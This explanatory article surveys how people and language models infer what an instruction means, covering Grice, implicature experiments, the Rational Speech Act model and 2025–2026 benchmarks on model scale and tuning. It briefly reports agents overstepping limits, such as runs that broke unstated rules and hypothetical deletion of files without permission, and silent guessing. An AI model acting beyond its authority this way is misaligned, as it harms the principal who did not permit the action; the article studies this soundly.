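# Intent Inference in Instruction Following and How It Changes with Model Scale

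## Words, meaning, purpose and authority in an instruction

Intent inference means using the words of an instruction, the situation and assumptions about the speaker to work out what the speaker meant. People do it constantly and mostly without noticing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do it too, because nearly every instruction that people type leaves something out. Many of these models now work as agents, using software tools to move files, send messages or run programs on behalf of a person, called their principal. When an agent misreads an instruction, the result can be worse than a chatbot's useless answer, because the agent may have moved the wrong files before anyone looks.

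A model can err in following an instruction by taking the words literally when they plainly depart from what the person meant (brittle literalism), by acting beyond what the person permitted (overreach), or by choosing whatever reading will please, despite evidence that the person meant something else (sycophantic guessing). Researchers disagree about how these errors change as models grow more capable, partly because they don't distinguish between the different things a single request contains.

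### One request, four layers

Suppose a finance manager types "archive the old reports before Friday" to an agent with access to her company's shared drive. The *literal content* of the request is what its words mean in ordinary English without context, which is to put the reports that are old into an archive at some time before Friday. The *intended meaning* is what she meant by those words on this occasion, which might be to archive last year's quarterly reports and everything earlier. The *purpose* is the goal the request serves. In this case, auditors arrive on Friday, and she wants them to find only current figures in the folder. The *authority* is what she has permitted the agent to do. It may move files within her own team's folder, but it must check with her before touching any document under legal hold (an order to preserve evidence for a lawsuit).

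An instruction's literal content, intended meaning, purpose and authority usually agree, but any two of them can differ. The folder holds a report from 2021 that the team copies every month as a template. The literal content covers this report because it is old by any ordinary standard, but she did not mean to include it. An agent that copies the old reports into an archive and leaves the originals in place satisfies the literal content, since that is one normal sense of "archive", but not the purpose, because the auditors will still find the clutter. The words "the old reports" also fit the reports of the sales team next door, which lie outside the agent's authority.

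Intended meaning can also differ from purpose. Suppose a draft from this March with wrong figures sits in the same folder. Removing it would serve the manager's purpose better than removing any other file, but she has forgotten it exists, and it is not among the reports she meant. Or suppose three of last year's reports are under legal hold. She meant all of last year's reports, but her standing rule still forbids moving those three, so her meaning is wider than the authority she has given. Finally, deleting the old reports would serve her purpose by keeping them from the auditors, but she has not permitted it. An agent that understands the purpose better will see more such shortcuts, and it still needs permission to take them.

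OpenAI uses the word "authority" differently. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, authority levels determine which instruction prevails when instructions from OpenAI, developers or users conflict, as *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. They don't determine how much a single person's instruction covers, which is the harder question in the manager's case, where only one person is speaking.

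### Meaning something without having thought of it

A speaker can mean to exclude something without having thought of it, so the intended meaning of an instruction is not always a thought in the speaker's head that the listener has to recover. *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) gives an example. Someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." The objection is valid even if the thought of excluding dice never crossed the speaker's mind when giving the order. Similarly, the finance manager can truthfully say that she did not mean the template, although she never thought about it.

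So a speaker can exclude something that never occurred to them, and a listener often can't count on hearing the exclusion stated. But a listener can also be overconfident in inferring what the speaker meant. Wittgenstein adds that if somebody drew a sharp boundary around the word "game", he could not accept it as the one he had always had in mind, because he had never wanted to draw one. Similarly, there may be no exact cut-off date that the manager meant by "old" and that an agent could discover, only a range of dates she would accept and others she would reject on sight. If she later says "I didn't mean that", her correction is good evidence of what she meant but not proof, because people can also say this to cover a change of mind.

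An instruction can be vague without being defective. "Stand roughly there" works well enough in a city square. Wittgenstein holds that an explanation needs to prevent only the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that somebody could imagine.

### Kinds of gap

A gap is something the instruction leaves open that the model must settle to act. Gaps come in three kinds. One is a missing object, as when an instruction doesn't specify which reports it refers to. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, created gaps of this kind for agents that maintain software systems, using phrases such as "the old one" where several candidates fit.

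An instruction can also leave out manner or extent, such as how old counts as "old" or whether the agent should go through the subfolders. At the extreme, the verb itself leaves almost everything open. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent pays, though it could equally have rejected the request or notified the user.

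The remaining kind is the unstated exception, like the template or the documents under legal hold. It is the hardest to notice because the instruction looks complete. A reader can't tell from "archive the old reports" that one of them should stay where it is.

Other papers classify missing information differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into four categories (goal, constraint, input and context), based on what made agents fail across 33 tasks. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies what people leave out, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, which searches the literature and writes long reports with citations. In 203 cases a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer, and in 176 of these the final wording contained information that the opening question lacked. The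 added information was the scope of the question (a period, place or population) in 45% of the 176, the precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%, with some overlap. Three people are a small sample. A gap that nobody noticed would also never have led to a reworded question, so unstated exceptions are probably more common than such logs suggest.

The kind of gap in an instruction also affects how visible the resulting failure is. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 48 tasks in a complete version and in six versions with something vague or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, permissions and a way to ask the user questions). With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of runs. When the goal was missing, they finished 13.8%, partly because some stopped to ask and nobody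 answered. When the restrictions were missing, they finished 77.5%, but every one of those finished runs broke a rule that the complete version contained.

The researchers scored the agents on rules that nobody had told them, so the result does not measure disobedience. It shows that, in these tasks, the agents' own sense of sensible limits was no substitute for stated limits. A missing goal tends to stop the work, so people notice it more readily than a missing exception, which lets the work go through.

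### Ambiguity and underspecification

Papers on this subject often use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" but do not agree on the difference. For She and colleagues, a word or sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, and a request is underspecified when the request and its context do not single out one course of action. "Reports" can mean documents or complaints about software bugs, but this ambiguity is harmless on a drive that holds no bug reports. "Archive the 2023 sales report" has no ambiguity that matters, but it is underspecified if the drive holds two versions of that report.

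*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification differently, and credits the distinction to *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025). Under its definitions, a request is ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the person wants solved, and underspecified if the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. The question "which reports does she mean?" is therefore a matter of ambiguity, while "how many months until the archive is full?" is underspecified if nobody has given the rate at which it fills. *AM-Bench* instead treats ambiguity as one form of underspecification and omission as the other.

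Li and colleagues gave models logic, planning and grade-school mathematics problems with one fact missing, and found that models had trouble choosing the right question to ask even where they could solve the complete problem. This finding concerns missing facts, so it does not establish how well the same models work out which folder a manager has in mind. The definition that includes context is the most useful for instructions. Under that definition, an instruction is underspecified when it and its context together fail to determine what should be done, whether because a word has two senses or because nobody supplied a detail.

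### What a model can do about a gap

A model has four options when an instruction leaves a gap. It can follow only the words. It can infer silently, choosing the first of January as the cut-off, leaving the template alone, and reporting only that the job is done. It can state an assumption and proceed, telling the manager that it took "old" to mean before this year. Or it can ask and wait for the answer.

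An agent's options depend on what the instruction leaves out. If an exception is unstated, the agent can still follow the words literally, because they determine an action, which is to archive the template along with the rest. It cannot really do this when the instruction leaves out the extent. "Old" doesn't specify a date, and any action implies one, so an agent that appears to follow the word literally has made a guess. Stating an assumption helps most when the person reads it while the action is still reversible. Asking takes the person's time, and if a manager has to approve every file, delegating the task saves her little or no effort.

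Wen and colleagues sorted the behaviour of three research agents into Ask, Assume and Unaware, the last for runs with no sign that the agent had recognised anything missing. Unaware was the most frequent for all three agents, but a model that fills a gap well without mentioning it can leave much the same record as one that noticed nothing. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can reach a confident answer by assigning values to things it never asked about, and that an assumption made early in a conversation shapes every later turn and may surface only at the end, if at all.

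Developers do not want models to ask about every missing detail. OpenAI expects its models to fill in details on their own when they work as agents, while taking care over real-world side effects. How a model behaves in practice depends heavily on its training.

### How models learn to follow instructions

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a neural network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model has learned a great deal about how people write and what they usually mean, but it only continues text. Given "archive the old reports before Friday", it might produce the next line of an office email. Developers then tune it to follow instructions.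 They train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and they reward responses that human raters or other models prefer, or that complete a task in a way a program can check. Some also write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic says the document directly shapes their behaviour but concedes that training may fall short of it. Both stages affect how a model handles gaps in an instruction. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge of what a finance manager is likely to mean by "old". Tuning has more influence on whether the model acts on that knowledge, states it or asks the user, and if raters prefer finished work to questions, tuning will push the model towards guessing.

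### What "a bigger model" can mean

Claims that bigger models read intent better, or worse, can refer to four different things.

*More parameters* is the plainest sense of scale, though even this count can be misleading because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

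*More training computation* is related but separate. For the standard design, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. One with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³. The model with fewer parameters has had more training. "Scale", properly speaking, covers these two quantities, and capability, meaning how well a model performs, is a different matter again.

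A later release usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, tuning, and perhaps the developer's policy on when the model should ask for clarification. If the newer model asks more often, the cause may be a change in that policy rather than in size.

*More reasoning effort* means that the same model, with unchanged parameters, deliberates longer before it answers or acts. This might reveal a gap, or it might produce a more elaborate justification for a guess.

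A result about one of these does not automatically hold for another, because each changes something different. Recent comparisons show that doing well on complete instructions does not reliably mean doing well on instructions with gaps. In the study by Wen and colleagues, two small specialist models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on complete questions but generally lost more points when the researchers removed details, although a higher starting score leaves more points to lose. In *AM-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna led the five models on complete instructions but came fourth and fifth on average when information was vague or missing. Unanswered requests for clarification do not fully explain this change, because the average order of the models stayed the same when Huang and colleagues credited each request with the same system's score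 on complete instructions. The harness also affected results, though less than the model did. Average success on the underspecified tasks ranged from 13.6% to 24.8% across the models and from 16.2% to 22.2% across the harnesses. The best harness depended on the model. Moving from one harness to another raised the success rate of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on underspecified tasks by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1.

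## How people infer what a speaker means

Philosophers and psychologists were studying how people infer what others leave unsaid long before anyone gave instructions to a language model. Their findings are relevant to models because models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other people, and because someone who types "archive the old reports" expects a model to interpret it roughly as a colleague would. Much of this research goes back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967.

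### Grice's account

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that a conversation is usually a joint effort with some accepted purpose, even if only a loose one. The people in it expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each point. Grice calls this the cooperative principle, and he sorts the more specific expectations, or maxims, under four headings:

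- *Quantity*: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- *Quality*: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

The maxims apply to practical help as well as to talk. In Grice's example, two people are mending a car, and one who needs four screws expects the other to hand him four, not two or six. Grice wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but he says they need to be broadened to cover directing what others do, which is the purpose of an instruction.

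These expectations let a speaker convey something without saying it, which Grice calls an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver standing beside a stranded car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver can reason as follows:

1. She said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating, so her remark should be relevant to his problem.
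3. A garage that was closed or had no petrol would be no help, so the remark is relevant only if she thinks that the garage is open and sells petrol, or at least may be and may do so.
4. She knows that he can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from thinking it.
5. So she has implicated that the garage may well be open and have petrol.

The driver will probably grasp all this at once. Grice requires only that such an argument could replace the intuition. The argument also shows where the inference can fail. If the passer-by is being unhelpful, step 2 is false. If she adds "but it closes at six", she cancels the implicature without contradicting anything she said.

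Sometimes the implicature concerns the speaker's own knowledge. Two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less specific than the questioner needs, and the speaker has no apparent reason to hold anything back, so he probably does not know the town. Similar reasoning about a vague instruction can be less conclusive. A manager who says "archive the old reports" may have no exact cutoff date in mind or may think it obvious. Grice accepts that several explanations can fit the assumption of cooperation equally well, and that the implicature is then indeterminate between them.

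### Questions that double as requests

People often phrase a request as a question. "Can you tell me the time?" is literally a question about an ability, and someone who says "yes" and walks on has misunderstood the request. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) reports a study of how people respond to such requests outside the laboratory. A caller telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area, asked each an everyday question and wrote down the reply.

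In the first experiment, the caller wanted to know when shops closed and asked in five different ways, each to 30 shops. When she asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", 97% of the merchants simply gave the time, and none answered the literal question with a "yes". "Do you close before seven tonight?" is a less conventional way of asking for a closing time, and a yes or no would answer it completely. Still, 84% of the merchants told her the time, most of them after answering the literal question, while 13% said only yes or no.

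Clark's last experiment, on credit cards, suggests that listeners also infer a plan from the speaker's choice of words. The caller asked some restaurants whether they took one card, either Master Charge or American Express. Of the 52 that did, only 2 also listed the other cards they took. When she asked "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?", about nine in ten of the restaurants that took cards told her which ones. Clark reasons that a caller who names one card probably owns it and needs only a yes, while a caller who asks about "any kinds" probably owns several and needs to hear the list.

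Context can also make listeners more likely to answer the literal question. The caller asked liquor shops whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. When she first said "I've got $5 to spend", about two-thirds of the merchants answered yes or no, with or without the price. When she said only "I want to buy some bourbon", half did, and the others gave just the price.

The merchants also checked that they had understood the question. In another set of calls, about the price of whiskey, around 60% of merchants asked the caller to repeat or clarify something, or repeated part of the question to themselves, because they had to get the brand and bottle size right. Only 14% did so when asked about the closing time. A merchant who misjudges what a caller wants loses a few seconds, so these calls are weak evidence of how far people would trust their guesses if a mistake had serious consequences.

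Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, concluded from experiments on politeness that when a request is phrased as a question, people ordinarily work out both the literal question and the request.

### "Some" and "not all"

If a colleague says that some of the reports are ready, most listeners will take her to mean that not all of them are, even though "some" would also be literally true if all of them were. "All" would have been more informative and no harder to say, so a speaker who chose "some" was presumably not in a position to say "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" belong to a scale of weaker and stronger terms, as do "might" and "must". Experimenters can easily test for it by showing people a sentence with the weaker term in a situation where the stronger one also holds, and asking whether the sentence is true.

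Noveck (2001), in *When children are more logical than adults*, found that children accept such sentences more often than adults do. In one experiment, about 87% of children aged eight and ten accepted French sentences equivalent to "Some giraffes have long necks", compared with 41% of adults. In another, participants saw two open boxes, one containing a parrot and the other a parrot and a bear, and learned that a closed box had the same contents as one of them. The closed box therefore had to contain a parrot. When a puppet said that there "might" be a parrot in it, 80% of seven-year-olds agreed, but only 35% of adults did. The adults' readings were easy to shift, though. Adults who had first practised on a similar puzzle agreed 75% of the time in a further experiment, which Noveck and Sperber (2007) recount in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*.

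Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, argue that children accept underinformative sentences because they are more forgiving than adults, not because they fail to notice the problem. They first repeated the usual result with 20 children aged five and six. The children watched animations in which, for example, a mouse picked up every carrot on the screen. A cartoon caveman who was learning English said "The mouse picked up some of the carrots", and the children judged whether he was right. They rejected only 29% of these underinformative sentences but nearly all the false ones. A group of 20 adults objected to every underinformative sentence.

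Katsos and Bishop then gave the same sentences to another 18 children, who could reward the caveman with a small, a big or a huge strawberry. For underinformative sentences, 16 of the 18 consistently chose the middle one. They kept the huge strawberry for sentences that were both true and informative, and the small one for false sentences. The other two children mostly gave underinformative sentences the smallest reward. So the children could tell that something was wrong with "some of the carrots", even though most children accepted it when they had to choose between right and wrong.

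The children's choice of strawberry does not establish that they inferred "not all". Noticing that the caveman could have said more is only the first step of that inference, and Katsos and Bishop claim no more than this. Their result still calls for caution in interpreting literal answers, including those from language models tested on implicature, because whoever gives one may have noticed that the speaker could have said more and decided to overlook it. Children's answers also depend on the task. In *Why children and adults sometimes (but not always) compute implicatures*, Guasti, Chierchia and colleagues (2005) trained seven-year-olds to give the most specific description of a situation. The children's acceptance of sentences like the one about giraffes fell from 88% to 52%, about the adult rate, but the effect had worn off a week later.

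### Does the inference take extra time?

The linguist Stephen Levinson holds that listeners draw scalar implicatures automatically and cancel them where the context requires it. According to relevance theory, the rival account, listeners start with what the words encode and go further only if that makes the remark relevant enough. These accounts imply different reaction times. If the implicature comes automatically, the literal reading should take longer, because the listener must first cancel the implicature.

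Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, compared two readings of "some" using sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true if "some" means "some and possibly all" and false if it means "some but not all". In one experiment, 22 people judged the sentences twice, once under instructions to use each reading. They took about 0.8 seconds and got roughly 90% right with the first reading, and took about 1.4 seconds and got roughly 60% right with the second. When other participants received no instruction about "some", about 60% of responses were "false", and these took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 for "true". Time pressure made people more literal, with 72% accepting the sentences when they had 0.9 seconds to respond and 56% when they had 3 seconds.

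These figures favour relevance theory over automatic inference, though Noveck and Sperber, who report them, both support relevance theory. The sentences about elephants and mammals are also strange things to say, and no speaker is using them for a purpose. But reading times for ordinary stories show the same pattern. In a study by Breheny, Katsos and Williams that Noveck and Sperber describe, people took longer to read the phrase "the class notes or the summary" when the story called for the reading "one or the other but not both".

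Grodner, Klein and colleagues (2010), however, reported evidence in *"Some," and Possibly All, Scalar Inferences Are Not Delayed* that listeners infer "not all" from "some" without delay. Huang and Snedeker (2018) replied in *Some inferences still take time*, which examines how intonation and predictability affect the speed of the inference. The delay therefore probably depends on the setting. Across the experiments, adults can read "some" as either "some but not all" or "some and possibly all", and small changes in the task alter how many choose each reading.

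### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice explains why a listener may draw an inference but gives no way to calculate how confident the listener should be. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned his idea into a calculation, now known as the Rational Speech Act model. In this model, a listener reasons about a speaker, who reasons about a simpler listener.

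Suppose there are several objects in view and the speaker picks out one of them with a single word. The *literal listener* knows only which objects the word fits:

L₀(o | w) = ⟦w⟧(o) / Σ ⟦w⟧(o′)

Here ⟦w⟧(o) is 1 if word w is true of object o and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the objects in view. The literal listener therefore assigns equal probability to every object the word describes.

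The *speaker* wants this listener to pick the right object and prefers words that make it likely:

S₁(w | o) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(o | w) − D(w)])

D(w) is the penalty for saying the word, for instance because it is long. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the more informative word. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

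The *pragmatic listener* works backwards from the word to the object, using Bayes' rule:

L₁(o | w) ∝ S₁(w | o) · P(o)

P(o) is the prior probability that the speaker would want to talk about that object at all.

Now suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the available words are "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The speaker says "blue". The word fits two objects, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.50. The pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, but one who meant the blue square had no such word, because "square" also fits the green one.

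Take equal priors, no word costs and α = 1. A speaker who means the blue square chooses between two words that each give the literal listener a 0.50 chance of being right, so she says "blue" half the time. A speaker who means the blue circle chooses between "blue", with a chance of 0.50, and "circle", with a chance of 1, so she says "blue" one time in three. The probability that "blue" means the blue square is therefore

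(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60.

With α = 4, a speaker who means the circle gives "blue" a weight of 0.50⁴ = 1/16 and the alternative a weight of 1, and so says "blue" one time in 17. The probability that "blue" refers to the blue square rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/17), or about 0.89.

| Object | Literal listener hears "blue" | Speaker says "blue" (α = 1) | Pragmatic listener (α = 1) | Speaker says "blue" (α = 4) | Pragmatic listener (α = 4) |
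|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Blue circle | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both calculations use the same objects, words and meanings. The listener's confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.89 only because it assumes a more careful speaker. If it assumed that the speaker picks any true word at random (α = 0), its confidence would return to 0.50.

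The priors matter as much. If the speaker was twice as likely to want to talk about the blue circle as about the blue square, then at α = 1 the probability of the square is only 0.43, and the listener should choose the circle. In an office, such a prior might come from knowing which file everyone has been discussing that morning.

Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 people. One group played the speaker and another the listener, while a third guessed which object a speaker had in mind with no word to help them, to estimate the priors. Frank and Goodman report that the model's predictions closely fitted people's judgments. However, a listener model with only literal meanings and priors fits the guesses in such games about as well, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Speakers in these games do choose informative words, but it is less certain whether listeners who play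 a single round take that into account.

### What listeners assume about the speaker

In the Rational Speech Act model, α and the priors are the listener's assumptions about a particular speaker. If people reason even roughly this way, they should interpret the same words differently depending on what they know about the speaker.

*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) varied what the speaker knew. In one story, Laura has received three letters and says that some of them have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 in bets over how many of the letters contained a cheque. If Laura had opened all three, "some" was a reason to bet against all three having one. If she said she had opened only some of them, that inference weakened, since she could not have known that "all" was true even if it was. The bets measure the effect in Grice's South of France example, where whether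 a missing word means "no" or "I don't know" depends on what the speaker knew enough to say.

Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect of Speaker-Specific Information on Pragmatic Inferences*, varied how reliable the speaker was and tracked where listeners looked. When a display holds a tall cup, a short cup and a tall jug, people who hear "pick up the tall…" tend to look at the tall cup before they hear the noun. They assume the speaker would say "tall" only to distinguish one cup from the other. Some participants were told that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and social skills, and heard the speaker misname objects and use unnecessary adjectives. These listeners largely lacked the early preference for the tall cup. They still understood "tall", but did not assume the speaker was using it to distinguish between the cups.

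### Where people go wrong

The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues have shown repeatedly that adults can know what a speaker knows and still fail to use that knowledge in time. In *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), a participant hid a roll of tape in a paper bag and then followed a partner's instructions for moving objects around a grid. The partner could not know what was in the bag, so "move the tape" could only sensibly refer to a cassette tape that both of them could see. Most participants nevertheless reached for the bag or moved it at least once.

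Researchers disagree about how deep this egocentrism goes. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) found that listeners use the knowledge they share with the speaker from the first moments, although objects that only the listener can see still distract them. This is consistent with the tape experiment, where participants often got it right but did not reliably use the relevant knowledge they had.

Speakers have a matching weakness. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud to convey one particular meaning. The speakers overestimated how often their listeners understood them. A person who knows what "the old reports" covers is therefore a poor judge of whether the phrase is clear, and may feel that she has left nothing out.

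### From conversation to instructions

People do not treat the literal content of an instruction as the safe reading and anything inferred beyond it as speculation. None of Clark's merchants answered only "yes" to "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" Reaction times show that people often reach the literal reading of "some" first, but that reading still relies on an assumption about the speaker. In the example of the blue square, the literal listener reaches exactly the same conclusion as a pragmatic listener who thinks that the speaker picks true words at random, which is a poor assumption about most speakers.

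But going beyond a speaker's literal words is only as justified as the assumptions behind it. Suppose a folder holds a draft budget, a draft contract and a final budget, and the finance manager types "delete the draft". This example works like the coloured shapes, because if she had meant the contract, she could have typed "the contract", whereas "the budget" would have fitted two files. On the same simple assumptions, an agent that thinks she chooses her words with moderate care should give the draft budget a probability of 0.60, and one that thinks she is very careful should give it 0.89. If she in fact typed the first true word that came to mind, the second agent would be 89% sure of a reading that is correct half the time. Its reasoning would be valid, but it would be overconfident because it had misjudged how carefully she chose her words. Language models face this danger as much as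 people do.

An agent with access to the whole drive is also in much the same position as the participant who knew what was in the bag, because it can see files that the manager has forgotten or never knew about. If she does not know that a draft contract exists, "the draft" is not ambiguous to her, and an agent that weighs both files equally misjudges her meaning because it knows about a file she doesn't. Checking which files she has opened recently would help the agent more than analysing the sentence further.

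## Whether larger models infer meaning better

A model can work out what someone meant and still act on a different reading, much as most children in Katsos and Bishop's experiment accepted sentences that they could tell were underinformative. Most experiments on model size test only whether a model can work out the meaning, by giving it a remark and some candidate meanings and checking which one it picks. Models with more parameters usually choose correctly more often, but tuning has mattered about as much as size, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

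### Indirect answers to yes-or-no questions

Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he answers, "I have to work." Most people take this as a no. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested language models on 600 exchanges like this one. They completed each exchange once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and counted a model as correct if it gave the right version the higher probability. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had to write the answer instead, because the researchers couldn't access their probabilities. Random guessing would score 50%. People averaged 86.2%, and some of their errors were on exchanges that allow both readings.

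Increasing size without tuning helped little. Base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned, scored close to chance when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 57.7%, and OPT, with 13 billion, got 61.0%. Larger models did better in a series of four tuned models from OpenAI, which scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3% from smallest to largest. These models differ in parameter count, but OpenAI has not published the counts. GPT-4, a later release, scored 81.8%. Its score rose to 86.5%, level with the average person, when Ruis and colleagues gave it five examples that explained the reasoning behind each answer (chain-of-thought prompting).

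The kind of tuning mattered as much as size. T0 and Flan-T5, which were tuned on standard datasets with one instruction per dataset, scored only 55.6% and 60.8%. The better models were tuned on more varied data, in which each example had its own instruction. OpenAI keeps its methods secret, so results from its models can't establish that this made the difference. Models from another developer, Cohere, provide better evidence because its Command model is a tuned version of its own 52-billion-parameter base model, so the two differ only in that training stage. With five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 65.1% and Command scored 75.4%.

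Without examples, the two models scored nearly the same, at 58.5% and 60.2%. Ruis and colleagues suspected that Command only needed to see the format, so they gave it examples with random answers. It did no worse than with correct answers, so it was not learning about implicature from the examples.

They also extended a straight line through the results for the two largest models of each family and estimated that GPT-3's base model would match people at 642 billion parameters and Command at 125 billion. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and newer base models soon did much better than GPT-3 despite being much smaller.

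### What pretraining and tuning each contribute

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to newer base models. OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute AI2, scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters, 70.5% with 13 billion and 75.5% with 32 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 63.8% with 0.6 billion, higher than GPT-3 with 175 billion. Qwen3 is a later release than GPT-3, and the gain most likely comes from more and better pretraining text. However, the test exchanges had been public since 2020, so that text may have included some of them.

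A model can give the right yes or no for poor reasons, so Yu and colleagues also had models explain what speakers were doing. In one item, someone who is asked "Are you going to the gym?" either admits to having slacked off lately or asks whether they ever do anything else on a Friday. Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain what each conveys and why a speaker might choose one over the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of ten against reference explanations that people had checked.

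Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. Scores rose at each later stage, generally to 8 or more after preference tuning, which trains a model to give responses that raters prefer. Only the training stage varied here. In direct comparisons, the fully tuned version of a model beat its base version in 80% to 90% of cases. But after an intermediate step, training on sample instructions and responses, the largest OLMo-2 model won only 43% of comparisons with its own base version.

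These scores probably exaggerate how much tuning improves understanding. Tuning trains a model to write explanations that people like, and GPT-4.1's ratings may reflect the writing as well as the insight. Model size and training data also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won 66% of comparisons with a much smaller version trained on the same text. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained on 36 trillion tokens slightly outscored a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 4 trillion.

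Tuning helps some model sizes more than others. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared models that differed in size and tuning. Each model saw sentences labelled X or Y and had to work out which of two features determined the label. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. When an instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect, and only OpenAI's largest models trained on human feedback came close. The largest models without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it.

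In a second experiment, the models had no informative instruction and had to infer the feature from up to 20 examples. The best model, again a large one trained on feedback, beat the human participants. Feedback training greatly improved davinci, the largest size, but made curie, the next size down, worse. Without feedback training, curie beat davinci.

Tamkin and colleagues then found a substitute for feedback training that needed little data. They tuned the ordinary davinci on 272 prompts in which two features could explain the early labels, and it caught up with the feedback-trained model on features absent from those prompts. Tuning on the same number of unambiguous prompts brought no improvement. So at least in this simple setting, the gain came from practice in resolving ambiguity rather than general practice at the task.

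Training can make up for smaller size on a narrow test. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on indirect answers, each paired with a written explanation of what the speaker meant. The best performed about as well as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which had no such training. Including the explanations raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points over training on the answers alone, and part of the benefit carried over to kinds of inference the models had not been trained on.

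### The older tests in 2026

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, updated the indirect answers as part of a larger benchmark in English and Chinese. They also used short written stories that test seven abilities, such as recognising irony, deceit or an indirect request. The results below are for English, with the models' built-in reasoning off or at its minimum.

| Model | Indirect answers (%) | Written stories, average (%) |
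|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.8 | 88.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 85.8 | 97.5 |

Scores on the written stories rise with parameter count in both the Llama and Qwen families, but scores on indirect answers do not. The models also differ in version, since the three Llama models come from different releases and the small Qwen model is a later version than the larger ones. Still, a model with 4 billion parameters beats one with 70 billion by ten points on indirect answers, so that benchmark is measuring something besides general capability, possibly a tendency to answer yes or no.

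On the indirect answers, Gemini-3.5-Flash scores within half a point of the human average that Ruis and colleagues reported. Higher scores would mean little, since people disagree about some of the exchanges. Most open models still score 10 to 20 points below people. Gemini also has little room left to improve on the written stories.

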